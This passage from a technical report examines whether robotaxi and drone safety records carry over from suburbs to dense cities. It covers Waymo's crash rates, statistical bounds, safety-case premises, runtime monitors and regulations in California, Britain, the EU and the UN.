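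IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. Waymo's cars, driving without a human, accounted for 64 of them over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, according to Smart Cities Dive.

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
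|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (small sample) | 4% higher |
| All four | 68% lower |

With 64 crashes, the overall reduction has a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76%, counting only chance variation and treating the human rate as exact. The estimate is probably conservative, because IIHS estimates that around half of human crashes go unreported, and some of those would have met the researchers' standard. Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Infobae's *Waymo lanza sus robotaxis sin conductor en Denver, San Diego y Tampa* (2026) reports the company's own figure of 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. That figure covers a rarer and more severe outcome, so it doesn't conflict with the 81%.

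The San Francisco result matters most here. Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers there, but the advantage was much smaller than in Phoenix. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference unless one of the cities had only a handful of crashes. If each city had 25 of the 64 crashes (a hypothetical split), the intervals for Waymo's crash rate would run from 4% to 58% below the human rate in San Francisco and from 65% to 84% below it in Phoenix.

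One possible explanation is that Waymo's system performs worse, relative to human drivers, on dense streets than on suburban ones. Another is that dense traffic gives other drivers more opportunities to hit a robotaxi, however well it drives. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the policy has much less control over being hit. Waymo (2023) cites a study led by the insurer Swiss Re as evidence that its advantage is larger when researchers account for who contributed to a crash. Police may also record a different share of minor crashes in each city, which would change the human crash rate even if people drove the same way. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the available figures.

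### Why the human benchmark must match the streets

Comparing a robotaxi with the average driver in a region can be badly misleading if the two drive on different streets. Suppose that people crash twice per million miles in the suburbs and eight times in the city centre, and that 90% of their driving is suburban, so they average 2.6 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that is exactly as safe as people on any given street, but covers 80% of its miles in the centre, will crash 6.8 times per million miles and look more than two and a half times as dangerous. The same comparison would make a robotaxi company that stayed in the suburbs look safer than it is.

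The remedy is to weight the human rates by where the robotaxi drives:

matched benchmark = Σ w × h, summed over kinds of street

Here w is the share of the robotaxi's miles on one kind of street, and h is the human crash rate there. In the example, the matched benchmark is 6.8, the same as the robotaxi's rate. The categories can also include time of day, but finer categories each contain fewer human crashes. Analysts also need to know how many miles people drive in each category, which is harder to find out than where they crash.

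Teoh and colleagues matched areas and years but used regional data for human mileage, so their comparison is fairly coarse. Regional mileage normally includes freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, while Waymo offered the public no freeway rides in those years. If the benchmark includes freeways, it is too low and the study understates Waymo's advantage. The error could differ between cities, which is another reason to interpret the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco cautiously.

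Cruise tried to match its benchmark more closely by comparing its first million driverless miles, nearly all in San Francisco, with 5.6 million miles that people had driven for ride-hailing companies in the same city. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises how the researchers behind that benchmark arrived at a human crash rate of one per 15,414 miles. They combined two datasets using assumptions that made human drivers look worse. They also had high confidence in a rate for a small part of San Francisco, but used a higher one for the whole city. A benchmark from the same location can therefore still favour the company that uses it if the boundary or the rate is unclear.

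That rate equals about 65 crashes per million miles, 16 times the human rate in the IIHS study. Most of the difference probably comes from what counts as a crash, since one study counted only crashes reported to the police. Comparing Waymo's 1.28 with Cruise's benchmark would therefore wrongly suggest that Waymo had eliminated 98% of crashes.

Even a perfectly matched human benchmark wouldn't measure the transfer gap, because a human driver isn't a locally trained policy. Cruise's system is the closest to a locally trained policy, because the company developed its cars mainly in San Francisco, while Waymo launched in the suburbs. But IIHS had mileage only for Waymo, so it couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise. Even if it had, the difference between the two companies' rates would have reflected their sensors, engineers and caution as well as where each started.

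### Why this isn't a zero-shot test

Zero-shot transfer requires a frozen policy, but Waymo changed almost everything about its system as it expanded. The public service in Phoenix began with Chrysler minivans and Waymo's fourth-generation technology. San Francisco got Jaguar cars and the fifth generation. Denver and San Diego started with a new minivan and the sixth generation, according to RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). Waymo also changed the software within each generation. When it expanded in May 2023, it released better detection of hand gestures, more flexible multi-point turns and improvements for driving in heavy fog.

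Crash rates also combine the effects of the policy with those of remote staff. Waymo said in *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) that no human controls the car, from inside or remotely. That rules out remote driving but not remote advice to a car that is stuck. If staff have to advise cars more often in a dense city, some of the city's difficulty will show up in their workload instead of in crashes.

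Waymo also chose when to launch. In a new area, it typically starts with a specialist behind the wheel, then carries employees without one, and then opens to the public. Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana wrote in *To our fellow San Franciscans* (Mawakana, 2022) that the company had removed the specialist after measuring the system against Waymo's own safety criteria. This is responsible practice, but it makes the public record selective. If a version did badly in San Francisco during private testing, Waymo could fix it before any passenger rode in it, and its failures would not appear among the driverless crashes.

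The most recent launches may be closer to real transfer. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) claims that the company has built a "generalizable Driver" and a repeatable procedure for starting in new cities. Infobae reports that Waymo spent months checking its technology on local streets before opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Checking doesn't necessarily involve training, so the system may have needed little change. Waymo could support its claim by publishing how the system performed in its first week of supervised driving in each city, before engineers adjusted anything, and what they changed afterward.

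Waymo's record shows that a company can start a driverless service in the suburbs, extend it district by district into a dense city, and end up with fewer crashes per mile than human drivers have there. This took years of local driving and several new versions of the system. The record therefore supports step-by-step expansion, at least for a company with Waymo's resources, but not deploying a policy downtown after training it only in the suburbs.

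Expanding by district can also miss problems that affect a whole city at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped where they were and jammed major intersections. A car might meet a single dark traffic light in any month of testing, but when hundreds go dark in a city full of robotaxis, the cars may all hesitate in the same way at once because they run similar software. The crash rates don't count cars that block an intersection without hitting anything. A company could look for such failures by simulating a district where every signal goes out while many of its own cars are driving there.

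## From a test score to a safety claim

A company has to decide whether its robots are safe enough for a city before they have a crash record there. It has a driving record from elsewhere and some test scores. To turn these into a claim about the city, it needs a safety case whose steps outsiders can check one at a time.

### Where the claim applies

SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions under which a system is specifically designed to function. These conditions can include weather, location, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic.

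A second standard, ISO 34503, gives developers a vocabulary for describing an ODD. Connected Automated Driving's *New ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* (2023) lists its three groups of conditions: fixed scenery such as roads and bridges, the weather and other atmospheric conditions, and everything that moves. The standard itself, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), has headings as specific as lane layout, road surface, roundabouts, rainfall, lighting and data connections.

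The word "urban" specifies almost none of this, since it covers the same city-centre streets at 4 a.m. and at midday. Here is how a delivery car's ODD might replace vague limits with measurable ones (the figures are illustrative).

| Condition | Vague limit | Measurable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Urban streets | The streets on an attached list |
| Speed and view | A suitable speed | Up to 50 km/h with at least 25 m of clear view, up to 30 km/h with at least 12 m |
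| People | Normal pedestrian traffic | At most 20 people within 50 m |
| Weather | Good weather | Rain up to 4 mm per hour, no snow |
| Roadworks | None stated | Excluded where they close a lane |

The second row is a conditional limit, which the ISO format allows. With the braking figures used earlier, the car can stop within its clear view at either speed, so the limit makes it slow down for the double-parked van before anyone steps out.

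Measurable limits help only if the car can check them while driving. A map can supply the list of streets, but the car has to count people using its own perception, which may miss some. The ISO standard does not cover monitoring these conditions.

ISO also separates the ODD, which describes the system, from the target operational domain, which describes the place where the system will work. The standard is inconsistent about which should be larger. It first says the target domain is often broader, but soon afterwards says the ODD is generally expected to be. The important conditions for a move into a city are those that fall outside the ODD. ISO accepts that no written ODD will cover everything in a real place, so it calls for an objective boundary and a planned manoeuvre for when the system crosses it.

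### An argument with five premises

Once the ODD is fixed, the case for moving the policy can take this form:

1. The policy was safe enough in the source environment.
2. The target environment differs from the source only in ways that the company has identified.
3. The company's tests covered those differences.
4. The failures that remain are rare and mild enough.
5. The robot detects when it leaves the tested conditions and handles the situation safely.

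If all five hold, the robot is safe enough in the target environment. The company needs separate evidence for each, because even excellent test results can't make up for a difference that nobody identified.

The first premise is harder to support than it looks, because a good suburban record may mostly reflect streets where small errors rarely end in a crash. The record also covers the whole system, often in several versions, rather than the policy alone. A company can address much of this by counting drifts and interventions as well as crashes, and by relying mainly on miles driven by the version it intends to deploy. That would support a claim about the suburb, but how much it supports a claim about the city depends on how often the system encountered the city's hazards in the suburb.

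### How far a clean record reaches

Suppose a company's cars have driven one million suburban miles without a failure, meaning a crash that the policy should have avoided. If failures are independent and occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is exp(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

For a million miles, the bound is about 3 failures per million.

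Suppose that the cars encounter a parked van hiding a crossing 5 times per 1,000 miles in the suburb and 100 times per 1,000 miles in the city (both rates are invented). A million suburban miles without a failure would then include 5,000 encounters, so the failure rate is at most about 3 in 5,000, or 0.06% per encounter. A million city miles would include 100,000 encounters. Applying the same per-encounter bound gives at most about 60 failures from this hazard per million city miles, which is 20 times the suburban bound.

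This calculation assumes that encounters are alike in the two places. They probably aren't, because a suburban van often stands alone, while in the city an oncoming bus or a row of cyclists may occupy the space needed to get round it. If k is how many times more likely the policy is to fail in a city encounter, the bound becomes

(3 / n) × (encounters per city mile / encounters per suburban mile) × k

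With k at 5, the upper bound is 300 per million miles. The true rate could be far lower, but the suburban record isn't enough to establish that.

The clean suburban record limits all suburban failures combined to about 3 per million miles. In the worst case, they all come from the hazard that increases most in the city. So if encounters are alike in both places and no shared hazard becomes more than 20 times as common, the bound for all shared hazards combined is about 60 per million miles, and a company doesn't have to add up separate bounds for each one. The suburban record puts no limit on failures from hazards that are absent from the suburb, such as trams.

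Testing in the city would take far fewer miles. The cars would meet 5,000 hidden crossings in 50,000 city miles, and a clean record over that distance would give the same bound of 60 per million without assuming that city encounters resemble suburban ones. City driving would also include the trams.

### Differences that nobody listed

The second premise is the hardest to defend. Engineers can measure differences in junctions, traffic and sight distance, but they can't list differences they haven't thought of. Some of the distribution shifts described earlier, such as pedestrians stepping out sooner, also don't show up on a map.

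The best reply is to drive in the city under supervision and estimate how much is still missing. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, gives a simple estimate:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all events seen

Suppose safety drivers record 2,000 unusual events in the city, and 30 kinds of event appear exactly once. About 1.5% of future unusual events will then be of a kind the company hasn't seen. If unusual events occur every 10 miles, a car will meet a new kind about every 670 miles, which is probably too often to launch without a driver. If only one kind had appeared once, the interval would be about 20,000 miles.

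The estimate depends on how finely people sort the events. A team that files every blocked lane under one heading will rarely find anything new. The estimate also treats events as independent draws, so it doesn't account for something that affects the whole city at once, like the San Francisco power cut. It covers how often new kinds of events happen, but not how dangerous they are.

Comparing the city score with the forecast from suburban success rates, described earlier, is a further check. A match is encouraging, but it can also occur because two unlisted differences cancel each other out.

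### Whether tests can cover a city

ISO 34503 requires testers to compare their scenarios with the ODD to find out how much of it they have covered. The number of combinations makes full coverage difficult. The earlier table of differences had six rows that apply to cars. Adding rain and light makes eight conditions, and dividing each into three bands gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. A modest comparison needs 680 episodes per policy, so testing every combination would take about 4.5 million episodes per policy.

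Most of these combinations don't need separate tests. Some never occur, and others hardly affect the robot. Testers can also choose scenarios so that every pair of bands appears together at least once, which takes fewer than 20 scenarios instead of thousands. But covering only pairs can miss the double-parked van, which is dangerous because a short view, a high speed and a person about to cross occur together. Engineers have to find such cases by reasoning about how accidents happen, using stopping distances and crash reports.

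A simulator makes large numbers of tests practical only for the differences it can reproduce. The simulator that Wang and colleagues built for Singapore couldn't place cars realistically along the kerb, so no number of runs in it would have covered pedestrians hidden behind parked cars. A company therefore needs to check which differences on its list the simulator contains, and test the missing ones on a track or the road.

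Tests also have to extend past the operational design domain. ISO calls for scenarios both at its boundary and outside it, to ensure that nobody can use the system in conditions it wasn't designed for. In a city, a car that detects a crowd above its size limit has to keep control for some time afterward, so its makers also need to know how it drives in crowds slightly over that limit.

### Rare enough

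No practical amount of test driving can directly show that deaths are rare enough. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated the distances required in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The death rate for American drivers was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the formula above, an automated fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. With 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, that would take about 12.5 years. If the fleet's death rate were close to the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

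Robotaxi fleets have grown since then, but the 50 million Waymo miles in the IIHS study are still less than a fifth of the 275 million. They were enough to compare police-reportable crashes, though they are spread across four cities and several years of software. A company entering a new city would have to start counting miles again for any risk that depends on the city.

Engineers can reply by breaking a rare failure into more frequent steps. Return to the hidden crossing, which the cars meet 0.1 times per city mile. Suppose that the policy fails to slow down in one encounter in 1,000, and that a separate emergency brake fails to prevent the resulting crash one time in 100. To keep the example simple, suppose also that someone is always about to cross. The crash rate is then

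0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per mile

or one per million miles. Testers can measure each step with a few thousand trials, since neither is anywhere near as rare as the crash.

The multiplication works only if the brake's failure rate stays the same when the policy has already failed. If both depend on the same camera, low sun may make both fail at once. If the brake then fails half the time, the crash rate rises to 50 per million miles, although each component may have passed its own tests. Testers should therefore measure the brake in situations that the policy has got wrong. A dense city could link the two components' failures more closely, for example if deep shade between tall buildings affects both.

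Some companies also use near misses as early warnings, because they are much more common than crashes. This is sensible within one kind of place, but passing half a metre from a cyclist may be normal on a city street and alarming on a suburban one, so the ratio of near misses to crashes may differ between the two. A suburban ratio would then predict city crashes poorly.

### Mild enough

The harm from each failure also depends on population density. If people are spread evenly, the expected number in a falling drone's path is the population density multiplied by the area that the crash sweeps. For a swept area of 10 square metres, that is 0.0005 people at 50 per square kilometre and 0.05 at 5,000, so the same failure rate causes 100 times as many injuries.

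The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method that aviation authorities from many countries developed for drone flights, uses population density in this way. In version 2.5, the operator uses the drone's size and speed and the population density below to look up a ground risk class in a table. Higher classes require stronger evidence that the operation is safe. These are the starting classes for small drones.

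| People per square km | Drone up to 1 m wide and 25 m/s | Drone up to 3 m wide and 35 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 |

Suburbs mostly fall in the band under 5,000 and dense city centres in the next one, so the move raises the class by one for a tenfold increase in density. To keep the expected harm the same, the drone would need to fail a tenth as often. Safety measures such as a parachute can lower the class, but if the class is still above 7, the method does not cover the operation and the drone needs certification closer to that of a crewed aircraft.

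The density bands are a rough guide to how many people are below a drone. A census counts people where they live, so a business district can look almost empty on a census map and hold a large crowd at noon. A drone operator should use the density at the hour of the flight.

Density can make a car's failures more or less harmful. A failure in a city is more likely to involve a pedestrian or cyclist, who has no bodywork for protection, but city traffic is slower. A company could set one limit for minor contacts and a far lower one for hitting a pedestrian at speed, so that a drop in scraped bumpers can't offset a rise in serious injuries.

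### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

The fifth premise depends on a runtime monitor, a program that runs alongside the policy and checks whether conditions still match those that engineers tested. The simplest monitors check measurements, such as the rain rate or the car's position on the map, against the ODD. Others score how unfamiliar the sensor data look, for example with the variance that Yasarla and colleagues calculated from their library of driving situations. A monitor can also compare the policy's predictions with what happened a second later, which may reveal that local drivers behave differently.

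Monitors miss several of the dangers that matter most after a move. Sensor data don't reveal a pedestrian completely hidden behind a van, or a local rule such as New York's on right turns at red lights. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar scenes won't raise an alarm when a familiar hazard becomes 20 times as common, because each encounter still looks like the training data. The bound of 60 failures per million miles came from that change. To detect it, the company has to count hazards across its fleet and compare the totals with what its safety case assumed.

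False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 minutes of driving contain a dangerous unfamiliar situation, and that a monitor catches nine of them and gives a false alarm in 1% of the remaining minutes. Over 10,000 minutes, it will raise about 109 alarms, 100 of them false. If the car stops at every alarm, it will stop about once every hour and a half, and a fleet of 300 cars will make nearly 200 stops an hour. Engineers could raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor would then miss more of the dangerous situations.

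### When stopping is unsafe

In safety standards, a minimal risk condition is the safe state a car should reach when it can't continue, usually a stop. On a wide suburban road, the car can pull onto an empty shoulder. On a crowded street, a stopped car may hide a crossing from other drivers, push cyclists into traffic or block an ambulance. Pulling over made the Cruise crash worse, and Waymo's cars jammed intersections by stopping during the San Francisco power cut.

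California's new rules treat a stopped car as a safety problem in its own right. The rules, announced in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), add immobilised vehicles to the events that companies must report. Emergency officials can also declare a temporary no-entry zone, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes, so a car that can only stop where it is would fail to comply.

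A better response to an alarm has several levels. The car can first slow down and leave more space. If that isn't enough, it can request advice from remote staff, take a simpler route out of the district or continue to a place where it can stop without blocking anyone. At 20 km/h, a stopping place 300 metres away takes 54 seconds to reach, and the car has to drive safely throughout in conditions it has already classified as unsuitable.

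The main objection to the fifth premise is that the robot is most likely to need its fallback when its perception is least reliable. One remedy is to leave a margin by testing the car in harder conditions than the ODD allows. If the ODD allows up to 20 people within 50 metres and tests cover up to 30, a crowd of 25 takes the car outside its ODD but not beyond the conditions tested. A margin works well for crowds and rain, which increase gradually, but it doesn't help with a new kind of obstacle, which is either present or absent. The fallback can also use a simpler controller with its own sensor, and testers can assess it separately.

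This is much easier in a small, controlled place such as a parking garage. For automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lets a car continue if a brief positioning error made it appear to leave its ODD and it then confirmed that it was still inside. Recognised damage or misuse must lead directly to the minimal risk condition. At the permitted maximum of 30 km/h, among mostly parked cars, an unnecessary stop does little harm.

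### What safety standards require after a change

ISO 21448 is one of three documents that guide companies on what to redo when conditions change. It covers accidents in which nothing has broken, such as when a camera works but the network behind it fails to recognise a tram. The standard divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous, and the aim is to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups. Moving from a suburb to a city enlarges both groups, because harmless manoeuvres can become dangerous and new dangers appear. The developer then has to look again for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, test the system under them, and keep watching for more in service. Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate, is an accepted way to reduce the risk.

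UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires the developer to make a safety case and have an independent assessor review it. It doesn't prescribe particular road tests. The developer must also track safety performance indicators, which are measurements chosen to detect when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. When the ODD changes, the developer must work out which claims are affected and renew the evidence for them. The hazard counts described above would make good indicators for a move to a city. If the safety case assumed 100 hidden crossings per 1,000 miles and the fleet encounters 300, the developer needs to redo that part of the argument.

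AMLAS, a method from the University of York, concerns the learned component itself. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The data stage is the most important here because it requires evidence that the training and test data are relevant and complete for the intended place of use. The same suburban recordings can meet that requirement for a suburb but fail it for a city. AMLAS is mainly intended for supervised learning from fixed datasets, so it fits an imitation policy fairly well. A policy trained by reinforcement learning produces its own data during training, so its developers would have to adapt the data stage.

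None of the three sets a maximum failure rate. They make it harder to overlook a premise, but the company still has to decide how safe is safe enough and defend that decision. A thorough safety case can also become a very long document that nobody outside the company checks, and then its structure is of little use.

### Permission to enter a new area

Regulators differ in who approves an expansion and in what the company must show them.

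| Place | What an expansion needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Amended permit, updated safety case, 25,000 test miles for ordinary cars | Approved 28 April 2026, with some provisions phased in |
| Great Britain | A vehicle listing that covers the new conditions, a changed permit and, for taxi-like services in England, local consent | Permit scheme in force since 15 May 2026, full Act planned for the second half of 2027 |
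| European Union | Type approval for the system's ODD, plus any national permission for the service | In force, with a yearly limit on numbers that the Commission has begun to lift |
| United Nations framework | Safety case, audited safety management, several kinds of test, monitoring in service | Adopted June 2026, UN regulation expected in force January 2027 |

California has the most specific rules for expansion. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company needs approval before it deploys in a new geographic area, on a new type of road or at different hours, or raises its maximum speed by more than 15 mph. The list doesn't include a new version of the driving software. Carrying paying passengers also requires permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

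The application must include an updated safety case, supported by data from road tests or simulation, and a description of how the car reacts outside its ODD. The company must also have tested for at least 25,000 miles throughout the intended ODD, compared with 50,000 at each testing phase for a first permit. The provision doesn't set how many of those miles must be in the new area.

Driving 25,000 miles provides very little statistical evidence of safety. A clean record over that distance bounds the failure rate at 120 per million miles, with 95% confidence. The human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, and a system that crashed six times as often would still have a better-than-even chance of having no crashes in 25,000 miles. The requirement makes more sense as a check that the company has encountered the area's ordinary conditions, and the evidence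 for safety has to come from the rest of the application.

The department can also restrict a company's area, road types, hours or fleet size after launch, or require a person in the car. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. These powers fit the five-premise argument well, because new evidence often undermines only one part of an ODD. A regulator that could only revoke a whole permit might wait too long to act.

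Great Britain treats whether the car can drive safely and whether the service suits the town as separate questions. According to the government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the Vehicle Certification Agency assesses the driving. It can limit a vehicle's listing to an ODD, such as certain streets, one town or weather without snow. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency handles the service permit. The permit scheme started on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026).

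A taxi-like service in England also needs the consent of every taxi licensing authority in whose area it may operate. An authority that doesn't reply within six weeks, or refuses without written reasons, legally counts as having consented. The company needs consent again if it asks to change its permit, for example to add vehicles. But the authority doesn't have to assess how well the car drives, so its consent is no evidence for any of the five premises. It can contribute local knowledge that could help with the second premise, for instance that the road outside a school becomes impassable at half past three.

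EU law governs the approval of vehicle types and their driving systems, while member states decide where driverless vehicles may drive and run local services. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to register up to 1,500 vehicles of each fully automated type per year. In March 2026, the European Commission decided to lift this limit, starting with valet parking. It added detailed tests, such as placing the smallest unprotected road user the system can detect behind a curve, and sending an object across the car's path from a hidden position. The operating manual must also include a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain (ODD). Writing a list of such tests is feasible for a car park. A city has far more scenarios, and a car could pass every test on a fixed list and still fail in a situation that is common in the next district.

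The United Nations framework relies more on the manufacturer's own argument. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The forum adopted two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. One is a UN regulation, numbered 185 in the drafting record published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. UN official François Guichard expects it to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The other is a global technical regulation, which takes effect only through each country's rule-making, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

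GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the technical regulation's requirements: a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a safety case for the entire driving task, and monitoring after deployment. A manufacturer must provide evidence that its system poses "no unreasonable risk", which is close to the wording in California's rules. The phrase leaves room for judgement about new places, and authorities could disagree about the same evidence. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, supports the rules, but its advocacy director, in the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, called them the start of an evolving framework rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology.
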